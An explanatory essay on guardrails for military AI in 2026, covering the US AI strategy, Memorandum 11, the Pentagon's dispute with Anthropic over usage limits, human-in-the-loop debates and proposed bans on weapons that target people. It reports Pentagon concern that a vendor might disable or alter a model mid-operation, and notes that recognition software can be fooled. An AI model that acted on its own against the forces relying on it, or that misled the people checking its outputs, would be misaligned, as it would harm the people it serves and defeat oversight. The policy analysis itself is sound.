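The trust of allies and voters matters as well as that of soldiers. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that Western armed forces get much of their strength from legitimacy, since allies join operations and voters tolerate wars when they believe that law and democratic scrutiny limit the use of force. An army that loses its restraint through automation may strike faster but have fewer partners.

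The essay borrows a distinction from British targeting practice, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser asks "should we?" In a hypothetical case, a commander responsible for many deaths is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site. He is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Striking him there would be legal, but it would wreck the talks and produce pictures that allied governments could hardly defend. The essay argues that no algorithm resolves this, because somebody has to weigh things that have no common measure and answer for the result.

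Even so, the essay calls on governments to redesign the present system of oversight with AI's help. At the widely cited pace of the US campaign against Iran, a thousand strikes in 24 hours, there are about 86 seconds for each decision if they are made one at a time, or over fourteen minutes if ten teams work in parallel. Software could bring up precedents or warn that an ally will object, and a second system could act as a red team, challenging each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before the commander decides. This might improve oversight without slowing it, but the idea has not been tested. The essay acknowledges that AI can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Its author also expects that governments will have to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing,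 and would let the guardrails change as AI improves.

### Worth the delay, or faster?

Supporters often conflate the modest claim that guardrails are worth the delay they cause with the stronger claim that guardrails speed up adoption, so that over time there is no delay.

The modest claim depends on how likely a hidden fault is, how many people it would kill, how often testing would find it, and how many lives would be lost during the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loitering munition would save five soldiers' lives for every month it is at the front, and that proper testing takes four months. In wartime, the delay would lead to 20 deaths that the munition would have prevented. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the munition has a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, and that testing would find the fault half the time. Testing then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5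 lives on average, too few to justify the delay. If the chance of a fault is one in two and testing finds it nine times out of ten, testing saves 45 lives on average, more than twice the number lost to the delay. In peacetime the munition would save nobody during those four months, so even the less effective testing is worthwhile.

So the modest claim holds only if serious faults are fairly common, guardrails catch a good share of them, and the delay is short compared with the urgency of the need. It could easily be true of some weapons but not others. Counting only lives also leaves out other consequences, such as an ally closing an airbase after a bad strike, or commanders no longer daring to use a system.

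The strong claim, that guardrails bring a system into wide use sooner, holds only if they save more time than they add. A guardrail usually delays delivery, so it has to shorten the wait until units rely on the system by more than that delay. If an untested munition arrives in January and wary units take 18 months to adopt it, while a tested one arrives in May and they take ten, the tested one is adopted four months sooner. This requires that distrust be a large part of what keeps units from using the munition, and that soldiers know about the testing and believe in it. Reassurance won't speed adoption if the real obstacle is that too few munitions were bought or that the training budget ran out. A guardrail can also speed adoption by preventing an accident that would have grounded the whole fleet. This doesn't require anyone to feel more confident beforehand, but it helps only if the accident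 would otherwise have happened.

Supporters differ in how much of this they claim. Gillibrand says that her aim is "not to stifle technological progress", which implies only that any slowdown would be tolerable. ARI argues that a legal minimum of human involvement preserves military effectiveness, but an effective force need not have adopted AI quickly. The former intelligence official comes closer to the strong claim by denying that safety and performance conflict, although a high-performing system can still take a long time to test. The War on the Rocks essay argues that oversight could keep up with machine speed if it were redesigned.

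Scharre makes a more careful claim than some of his allies. He wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he calls it a "fallacy" to think that policies or ethical worries are what hold it back. He blames slow bureaucracies and purchasing, and a military culture that resists change. If he is right, removing the guardrails would gain little speed, but it doesn't follow that adding them would gain any. If purchasing is the main cause of delay, more trust among soldiers won't fix it. Policy and bureaucracy also overlap more than he suggests, since a policy created the senior review, and the people waiting for three signatures probably experience it as bureaucracy.

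Supporters of the bills need to defend only the modest claim. A senator can vote for an incident repository without believing that it will get drones to the front sooner. Promising speed as well may win over colleagues who worry about China, but it is a risky way to defend a test. If the test takes six months, the promise has failed, even if the test stopped the munition from hitting the milk tanker.

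## The case against: that guardrails slow deployment

Opponents of new limits object mainly to those six months. If the munition hits a milk tanker, there are pictures, an investigation and probably a hearing in Congress, but nobody opens an inquiry into the deaths of soldiers it would have saved during the delay. An official who has to sign for the weapon therefore has a strong personal reason to ask for one more test, even when that test leads to more deaths than it prevents.

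Delay can also postpone what an army learns from combat. An army that sends a mediocre drone to the front in January hears in February what went wrong and can send a better one in March. If it spends the winter testing instead, it starts learning later, against an enemy that has already fixed its first mistakes. Each new version of the software has to go through the checks again, so the army can fall further behind.

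Someone can accept this argument and still care about safety. But it holds only if guardrails cause a large part of the delay, and showing that requires measurements. Neither of the two documents that made the argument US policy in 2026 includes any.

### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It rests on the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a model does what people intend. Hegseth gave no figures for either risk and did not distinguish software that drafts memos from software that ranks targets. For the loitering munition, which risk was greater depended on how common hidden faults were and how often testing caught them, but the strategy assumes the same answer for every system.

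Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX's Texas headquarters that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An operational risk is something that could lose a battle, such as a fuel shortage. Under the new label, an official who holds up a system now has to justify the delay.

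The strategy also told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it, including the testing duties that still apply under the directive's own waiver for urgent need. This is an inference from the board's powers, not a report of anything it has done. Michael, who runs the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. If the tests that the Senate committee wants to write into law were enacted, the board could not waive them.

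Hegseth also ordered that the newest AI models reach troops within 30 days of their public release. The deadline matters because new models come out so often. If a company releases a major model every four months and the Pentagon takes 30 days to deploy each one, Pentagon staff have the latest model about three-quarters of the time. If a review takes five months, they never have it, because the next model is out before the review ends.

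However, each new version of Claude completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test it before approving it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute. All of that would have to fit into the 30 days. Good results for the old model are also only weak evidence about the new one.

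The order on contracts gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That language removes contractual guardrails, so the limits on use come from the law and the Pentagon's own policies. Hegseth also told his chief digital and AI office to bring those policies into line with the strategy.

The strategy covers the use of AI in the targeting cycle. One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Managers must report each month on how fast they deploy. The unclassified text calls for measures of speed, use and mission impact, but not of targeting errors. A manager whom the office ranks by speed and impact has little reason to look for those errors.

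Guidance on counter-drone weapons shows what treating delay as a risk can mean. Hegseth reissued it in corrected form in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under a Pentagon release apparently about the same guidance, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must document every refusal. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need.

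Reusing a valid safety review saves time without removing a check, so few supporters of guardrails would object to it. The ten-day target is riskier because a lawyer with a hard case may need longer.

### What Memorandum 11 requires

On 5 June the president extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum and has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

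Most of the memorandum's guardrails fall under assurance. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within the law and government policy. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The loitering munition could meet that definition if an operator could watch it and call it off, even if nobody had to approve each attack.

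The assurance rules also require agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a unit should not lose its software in the middle of a battle because a company has changed its policy. But the requirement also rules out any technical guardrail that the vendor controls. It is less clear whether it rules out a contract term that merely forbids a use. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

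Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed its language on rights and privacy as "lip service". The text is a little more careful than either description suggests, since it orders standard testing methods within 120 days and a plan for an AI test range. But Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) pointed out that it promises "rigorous oversight" without naming an overseer. The June memorandum also makes testing a duty, while the January strategy lists it among the obstacles, so officials can follow both only if testing is fast.

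### Four arguments for fewer limits

Opponents often run four arguments together, but each of them counts against different guardrails.

#### Rivals will not wait

Memorandum 11 describes competitors who use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If an enemy brigade lets its drones choose targets and an American brigade is not allowed to, the Americans could lose however careful they are. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy discussion has to include what adversaries are doing. Hegseth made a similar point when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

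Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, make this argument in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. They think international limits matter only if they come with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating. A country that holds back alone has not achieved arms control and may only have made its own forces slower and more vulnerable.

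This is a strong argument against limits that an enemy can exploit, such as a ban on searching for targets without a radio link. But an enemy gains little from an incident repository or a check that the software can recognise a European farmyard.

Rivalry is a weaker reason to skip tests, because a rival who fields untested drones gets a head start but also gets the drones' faults. Hegseth also expects the race to last for "the foreseeable future", so if the race alone justified a waiver, it would justify one every year, even in peacetime. The evidence from Ukraine doesn't settle the matter either. The Straits Times attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones, which shows that drones matter a great deal, but not how many of them chose their own targets.

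#### Some attacks leave no time for approval

An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only a few seconds to respond, and almost everyone in the debate accepts that a machine may have to fire before the crew can approve it. Directive 3000.09 and Gillibrand's bill both make exceptions for such defences. On 17 July, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan House bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI, but it also exempts missile defence and other systems that stop incoming weapons.

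Wesley and Poynton argue that anyone who accepts this exemption has already accepted that a weapon can act lawfully within limits a commander set beforehand, and need only decide which missions are suitable. They imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander draws the boundaries, describes the target, and sets the software's confidence threshold and the conditions for aborting. The system records everything. In their view, human judgment has already shaped this mission, and an exhausted operator who clicks "approve" in the last second may add nothing to it.

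This is close to what Directive 3000.09 already allows. But the commander has to judge a situation that doesn't exist yet. The limits may specify a rocket launcher, a patch of farmland and a score of at least 90 percent, but the commander can't know that a family will pull up beside the launcher twenty minutes later. A longer mission or a busier area makes that more likely. Wesley and Poynton seem to accept this, because they want the strictest requirements for direct human review where a weapon operates in populated areas or selects people as targets.

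Missile defence is also an unusually easy case. An object diving at a warship is very unlikely to be civilian, and the attacker chose the timing. A force striking a parked truck can often choose when to fire, and may well have a minute to spare. The exemption is good evidence that one rule won't suit every weapon, but much weaker evidence about weapons that search for targets.

Wesley and Poynton also question whether the human is safer than the algorithm. They quote John Murray, a retired general, who recalled that the Army could consider a young tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 percent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. Experimental algorithms scored about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. If that gap held in combat, it would be hard to argue that giving the gunner the final say is safer. But the scores come from different tests, and neither shows how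 well the gunner or the algorithm would do with smoke, decoys and farm buildings in view.

#### Jammed links cut off the approver

A rule that a person must approve each attack works only if the approval can reach the weapon. If an enemy jams a loitering munition's radio ten minutes into its flight, the munition can break off, attack a launcher that its operator selected earlier, or keep searching by itself. If it attacks that launcher, a person has stayed in the loop despite the jamming.

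A strict approval rule is hardest to apply to mobile launchers, because an operator can't select a vehicle in advance if nobody has found it. Like Schiff's bill, the rule would therefore protect these launchers from attack, which is a real military disadvantage.

Without a link, though, nobody can supervise the munition or call it off. Safe use then depends on the limits its commander set before launch and on how well testers established what the software does in conditions such as dusk among farm buildings. Jamming therefore strengthens the case for testing, even though it weakens the case for late approval. An opponent who cites jamming to argue against both is asking troops to rely on software that hasn't been properly tested and that nobody can correct in flight.

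#### The law already binds the user

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". On this view, an officer who uses AI to carry out an unlawful attack is as accountable as one who uses a rifle, and special rules for the software mostly repeat existing duties. Another argument is that voters choose the president and Congress but have no say in a software company's terms of service.

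This argument works well against guardrails that only restate the law, but badly against those that deal with error. An officer who reasonably relied on a wrong label may have broken no law, even though the tanker driver died. The law of war already applied when US forces struck the girls' school in Iran. Small Wars Journal's report on the Kelly amendment puts the death toll at 175, mostly young girls. It quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed people who had not updated a database and others who had built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Punishing someone afterwards might make other officers more careful, but it would not correct out-of-date entries.

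Many of the rules that bind the user are also Pentagon policy rather than law. No US statute binding on the Pentagon forbids autonomous weapons outright, so "any lawful use" would include them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly over whether the law alone sufficiently limits military use of AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, officials demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions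 but kept those two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on autonomous weapons by citing Claude's unreliability, and its limits on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

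Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, this is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander under fire can't wait for a company to answer a call.

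His warning about sabotage was less well supported. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, change or shut down Claude once the model is running on Pentagon systems.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

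Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. The formal designation followed in early March.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
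|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its public criticism, without due process | The Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might restrict what Claude does |
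| Effect | Strikes down that designation and Hegseth's wider ban, but the Pentagon may choose another vendor | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions but held that the label doesn't require a bad motive and depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They noted that Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

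Her dissent matters beyond this case. If openly stated limits can make a company a supply chain risk, any vendor that builds refusals into its model takes a legal risk when it sells to the Pentagon.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

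#### What the limits cost in time

US forces were already using Claude in operations with both limits in place. Small Wars Journal reports that they used it in January in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on the first day of the campaign against Iran.

The break was more disruptive. The president and Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out, and the Pentagon's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, which ran out on 1 September. These were deadlines, not engineers' estimates of how long replacing Claude would take. In late September, ETV Bharat still described the removal as continuing, though court orders had by then blocked part of the ban. The Pentagon had other suppliers. Lopez reported in January that Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join it that month. OpenAI announced a deal around the time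 of the break.

Each side can blame the other for the lost time. The Pentagon would say that a vendor should not have restricted lawful uses. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon gave up a working system to gain two uses it claimed not to want. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If he meant it, the Pentagon was defending the principle that a supplier doesn't set limits, and the case is little help in judging whether those limits would have slowed anything the Pentagon planned to do.

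### Has the administration softened its line?

The government has softened towards Anthropic in some ways. Hegseth's announcement had barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, but government lawyers soon told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under a general licence, they could also use it to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos at about the same time.

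Official statements have also become more supportive of human control. JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". A week or two later, Memorandum 11 listed controllability and testing among the government's duties.

None of this changed the January orders on waivers, 30-day deployment or contract terms, and Hegseth celebrated the September ruling. A change may come from Congress instead. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions language in next year's defence legislation that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If that became law, the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use", but a company that refused would lose only the contract.

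## The case that a human approver is not enough

Anthropic, JD Vance and the senators behind the 2026 bills disagree about much, but they all want a person to take part in decisions to kill. Some critics, including a business professor, a US Army lawyer and the Red Cross, think a person who approves a strike at the last step has too little control, because software has already determined most of what that person sees.

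For example, the commander can reject the truck beside the barn, but the screen doesn't show the launcher that the software missed, or how close the software came to labelling the truck a milk tanker. To check, the commander would need another source of information and the time to consult it.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) say in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that many approvers won't check the software's recommendations even when they could. People tend to build a story from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it didn't exist. Their later judgments stay close to the first suggestion they hear. Officers also have a career incentive to accept the recommendations, because one who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the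 software.

The main example is Gaza. The magazine +972 reported that automation raised one Israeli targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Its anonymous sources said that officers felt judged by how many targets they produced, and that some spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male. The Cove recounts that the Israeli army called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", so they are weak evidence of what happened. It is still plausible that if software produces targets faster and superiors reward approvals, officers will spend less time on each target, even if the rule requiring human approval stays the same.

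Here the commanders chose the pace, so they could also slow it down. In nuclear early warning they can't, since a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. Amoroso and his co-authors doubt that faster detection by AI would give leaders more time to think, as some planners hope. Someone has to verify an alarm that could start a nuclear war, and that takes longer when the alarm comes from software nobody can fully explain. If the software gave its warning three minutes sooner but confirming it took four minutes longer, leaders would have one minute less to think.

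### Moving judgment to the design stage

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the main safeguard should not come at the last step. He considers late human overrides the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat because the stakes are high and time is short.

Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers have to judge each one by its movement, its timing and whether its behaviour fits the local routine. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. If a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, Santoro sees no reason to expect one person under pressure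 to do better.

Whoever decides has to weigh missed threats against harm to innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 white vans pass through an area and ten carry explosives. At one setting, the software flags nine of the ten, along with 5 percent of the harmless vans, or about 50. At a stricter setting, it flags only six of the dangerous vans but about ten harmless ones. The stricter setting lets three more bombs through but puts about forty fewer innocent drivers at risk. Santoro wants the choice between them to come from doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders before the system is deployed, not from whoever is on shift. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden jump in flagged vans, instead of second-guessing each flag.

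Santoro's argument about the trade-off is convincing, but his argument against the late veto assumes that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". That is true of an analyst who only watches the same video as the software, but another operator might have just heard on the radio that a friendly patrol is driving a white van today. Watching for patterns also has a drawback that Santoro doesn't address, which is that several wrong strikes must happen before anyone can see a pattern.

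DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop using the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". Which term applies depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. Calling someone "in the loop" also sets no minimum for what that person must do. The Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator may have only a moment to press the button that authorises it to fire. The operator counts as a human in the loop even if there is no time to think.

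Looking only at the operator can also hide other people's mistakes. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with a test of meaningful human control, which he defines as a person's ability to "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can exercise that control when designing and testing a system, operating it or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking two four-year-olds towards a road. After years of teaching his own child, the father trusts that child to stop when told, but he is ready to grab the hand of the neighbour's child.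 By the same reasoning, a munition that engineers had tested for months over wet European farmland would need less supervision there than a new one.

He would also apply the test to target-finding software. In a 2020 Army demonstration, one program merged data from different sensors, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets to weapons. Together they did most of the target selection, but Directive 3000.09 did not cover them because they were not part of a weapon.

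DiNapoli's test doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an attack, which is its weakness. Earlier definitions from the Red Cross and the campaign group Article 36 did require this, and he drops the requirement because states already use defensive weapons that don't meet it. He acknowledges that the Red Cross has doubted that control during development can make up for little or no control when the weapon attacks. A thoroughly tested munition that nobody could recall might pass his test, though many people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" want to prevent such weapons.

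Moving judgment to earlier stages also spreads responsibility among more people. DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends a drone after a man in a blue hat. If several men in the area wear blue hats and the drone kills the wrong one, the commander gave a poor description. If the drone mistakes yellow for blue, the fault may lie with the people who built or tested it. Santoro would extend military law's distinctions between mistake, negligence and intent to engineers and buyers. This is fair in principle, but the McCain case suggests it would be hard to do. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but DiNapoli cites a press report that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering system had faced any known consequences.

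### Giving the approver a real chance to refuse

Amoroso and colleagues want to keep the approver because people and software make different mistakes. Researchers have found images that fool a recognition model but a person would identify correctly at a glance. So an approver can be worse than the software overall and still be useful. Suppose the software mislabels 20 milk tankers as launchers and the approver spots 12 of them. The approver has saved 12 crews, even if the same person would have made 40 mistakes searching the video alone. The approver may also reject some real launchers, and the benefit disappears if the approver reads the label without looking at the picture.

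Their three measures are meant to make that second look possible. Designers should slow the process down before high-stakes decisions, warn users when they are likely to rely on the software too much, and leave out information that doesn't help. Commanders should set out who is responsible for what during design, deployment and use. Training should cover "reflective skepticism", including about vendors' claims, as well as how to operate the software. The authors don't test whether any of this works. Training is probably the weakest of the three, because an officer with 20 seconds per target gets no more time by being sceptical. The pauses would help more, but an official following Hegseth's January strategy might well treat a deliberate pause as a barrier to remove.

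Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, would build the safeguards into the software around the model. They mainly want to stop suppliers from controlling what an army can do, a worry prompted by the Anthropic dispute, and so they would put a layer of state-owned software between a company's model and the people who use it. They ask that system for four properties:

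- **Contestability:** the commander can reject the truck as a target without bringing the rest of the work to a halt.
- **Traceability:** the commander can see which model and version produced the label, from what data and under which rules.
- **Escalation:** a doubtful or high-consequence case goes automatically to someone more senior.
- **Non-self-execution:** the model's output cannot set off an attack by itself.

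The first two would help with the launcher and the tanker immediately. Escalation is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as doubtful. A model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so a rule based on scores alone would miss the worst cases. The last property would rule out a loitering munition that chooses its own target. Read literally, it would also rule out a ship's automatic missile defences. Wei and Shu withhold their methods as trade secrets and call their argument conceptual, so their paper is best read as a list of requirements.

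Armies could also improve the moment of approval itself, which is the best practical reply to Santoro. The Cove describes an Australian commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. The article suggests some procedures that units could try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
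- Someone flags a recommendation if the model has recently changed or if nobody knows where its training data came from.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer works through five set questions.
- The unit reviews each AI-recommended strike afterwards and records which model it used.

One of the legal officer's questions is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which directly addresses the critics' shared complaint. If everything the commander knows about the truck came from the software, the answer is no, and the commander has a reason to wait. But asking and answering five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, so the script would probably work better for strikes that can wait a few minutes.

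Some critics go further than Santoro and say that people can't control systems that process so much data so fast. DiNapoli replies that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument to control an orchestra. He is right that control doesn't require matching the machine's speed. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, while an officer looking at a neatly labelled box may have no sign that the label is wrong.

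### Banning weapons aimed at people

Other critics conclude that armed forces should not have some of these weapons at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would accept certain autonomous weapons but not those that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines.

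The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would pose no serious risk of unlawful killing. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, and also soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

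It would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location, which can change. For example, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

Under these rules, the munition over the farmland could still search for rocket launchers if its users could predict and limit its effects. It couldn't attack a barn for holding enemy rockets, although a human commander could still choose to, and a version that targeted riflemen would be illegal. The rules would keep software from making the hardest judgments, but it could still get easier ones wrong, such as by mistaking a milk tanker for a launcher, and preventing those errors would depend on testing.

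Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, also wants a ban on weapons that target people. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that autonomous weapons can't tell a combatant from a child, let alone recognise surrender. Her evidence doesn't show that this is true of every present and future system, and better software would weaken the claim. Her other argument would still apply if the software improved, because a weapon that could reliably tell friend from foe could also pick out particular people or groups, which would make it useful to a government that wanted to assassinate its critics.

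Hehir also objects to scale. The law of war requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage for each attack separately. A strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, but a thousand such strikes in a day would kill 10,000, and the law has no rule for weighing that total. This is a serious problem, but a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't solve it, because software that only recommends targets can lead to just as many strikes, even with a person approving each one.

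Human Rights Watch has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2012, when its report *Losing Humanity* helped to popularise the three "loop" categories. DiNapoli cites its argument that a weapon is effectively out of the loop if its supervisor has little real chance to intervene. Human Rights Watch concluded that the law should forbid such weapons, whereas DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon needs a better test.

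### The international standards on offer

Governments have put forward several phrases for the human role, with different legal force:

| Who | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles from 2021, revised in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight" | Ministry of Defence rules from 2024 |
| 42 states | "meaningful human control" | Joint statement at the UN talks, September 2025 |
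| UN expert group | "context appropriate human judgment and control" | Draft under discussion in March 2026 |

The wording matters less than the table suggests. The same law of war applies whichever phrase a state uses, so a commander must still distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the expected harm and take precautions. Britain uses the 42 states' phrase as well as its own. The United States has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control. DiNapoli thinks this is partly because it has sometimes taken "control" to mean steering by hand.

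Soldiers in a coalition face the practical problem of knowing which standard applies. Australia didn't join the 42-state statement, and it had not set its own standard in published doctrine when The Cove's article appeared. In practice, its commanders work to whatever standard an ally has built into the targeting tool.

#### The talks in Geneva

States negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It already restricts mines and incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block one.

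A group of government experts met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. The July draft would have banned weapons whose effects a user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for human judgment and control and for testing in realistic, varied conditions. The ICRC wanted to keep all of that, but complained that the draft didn't ban weapons aimed at people and had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

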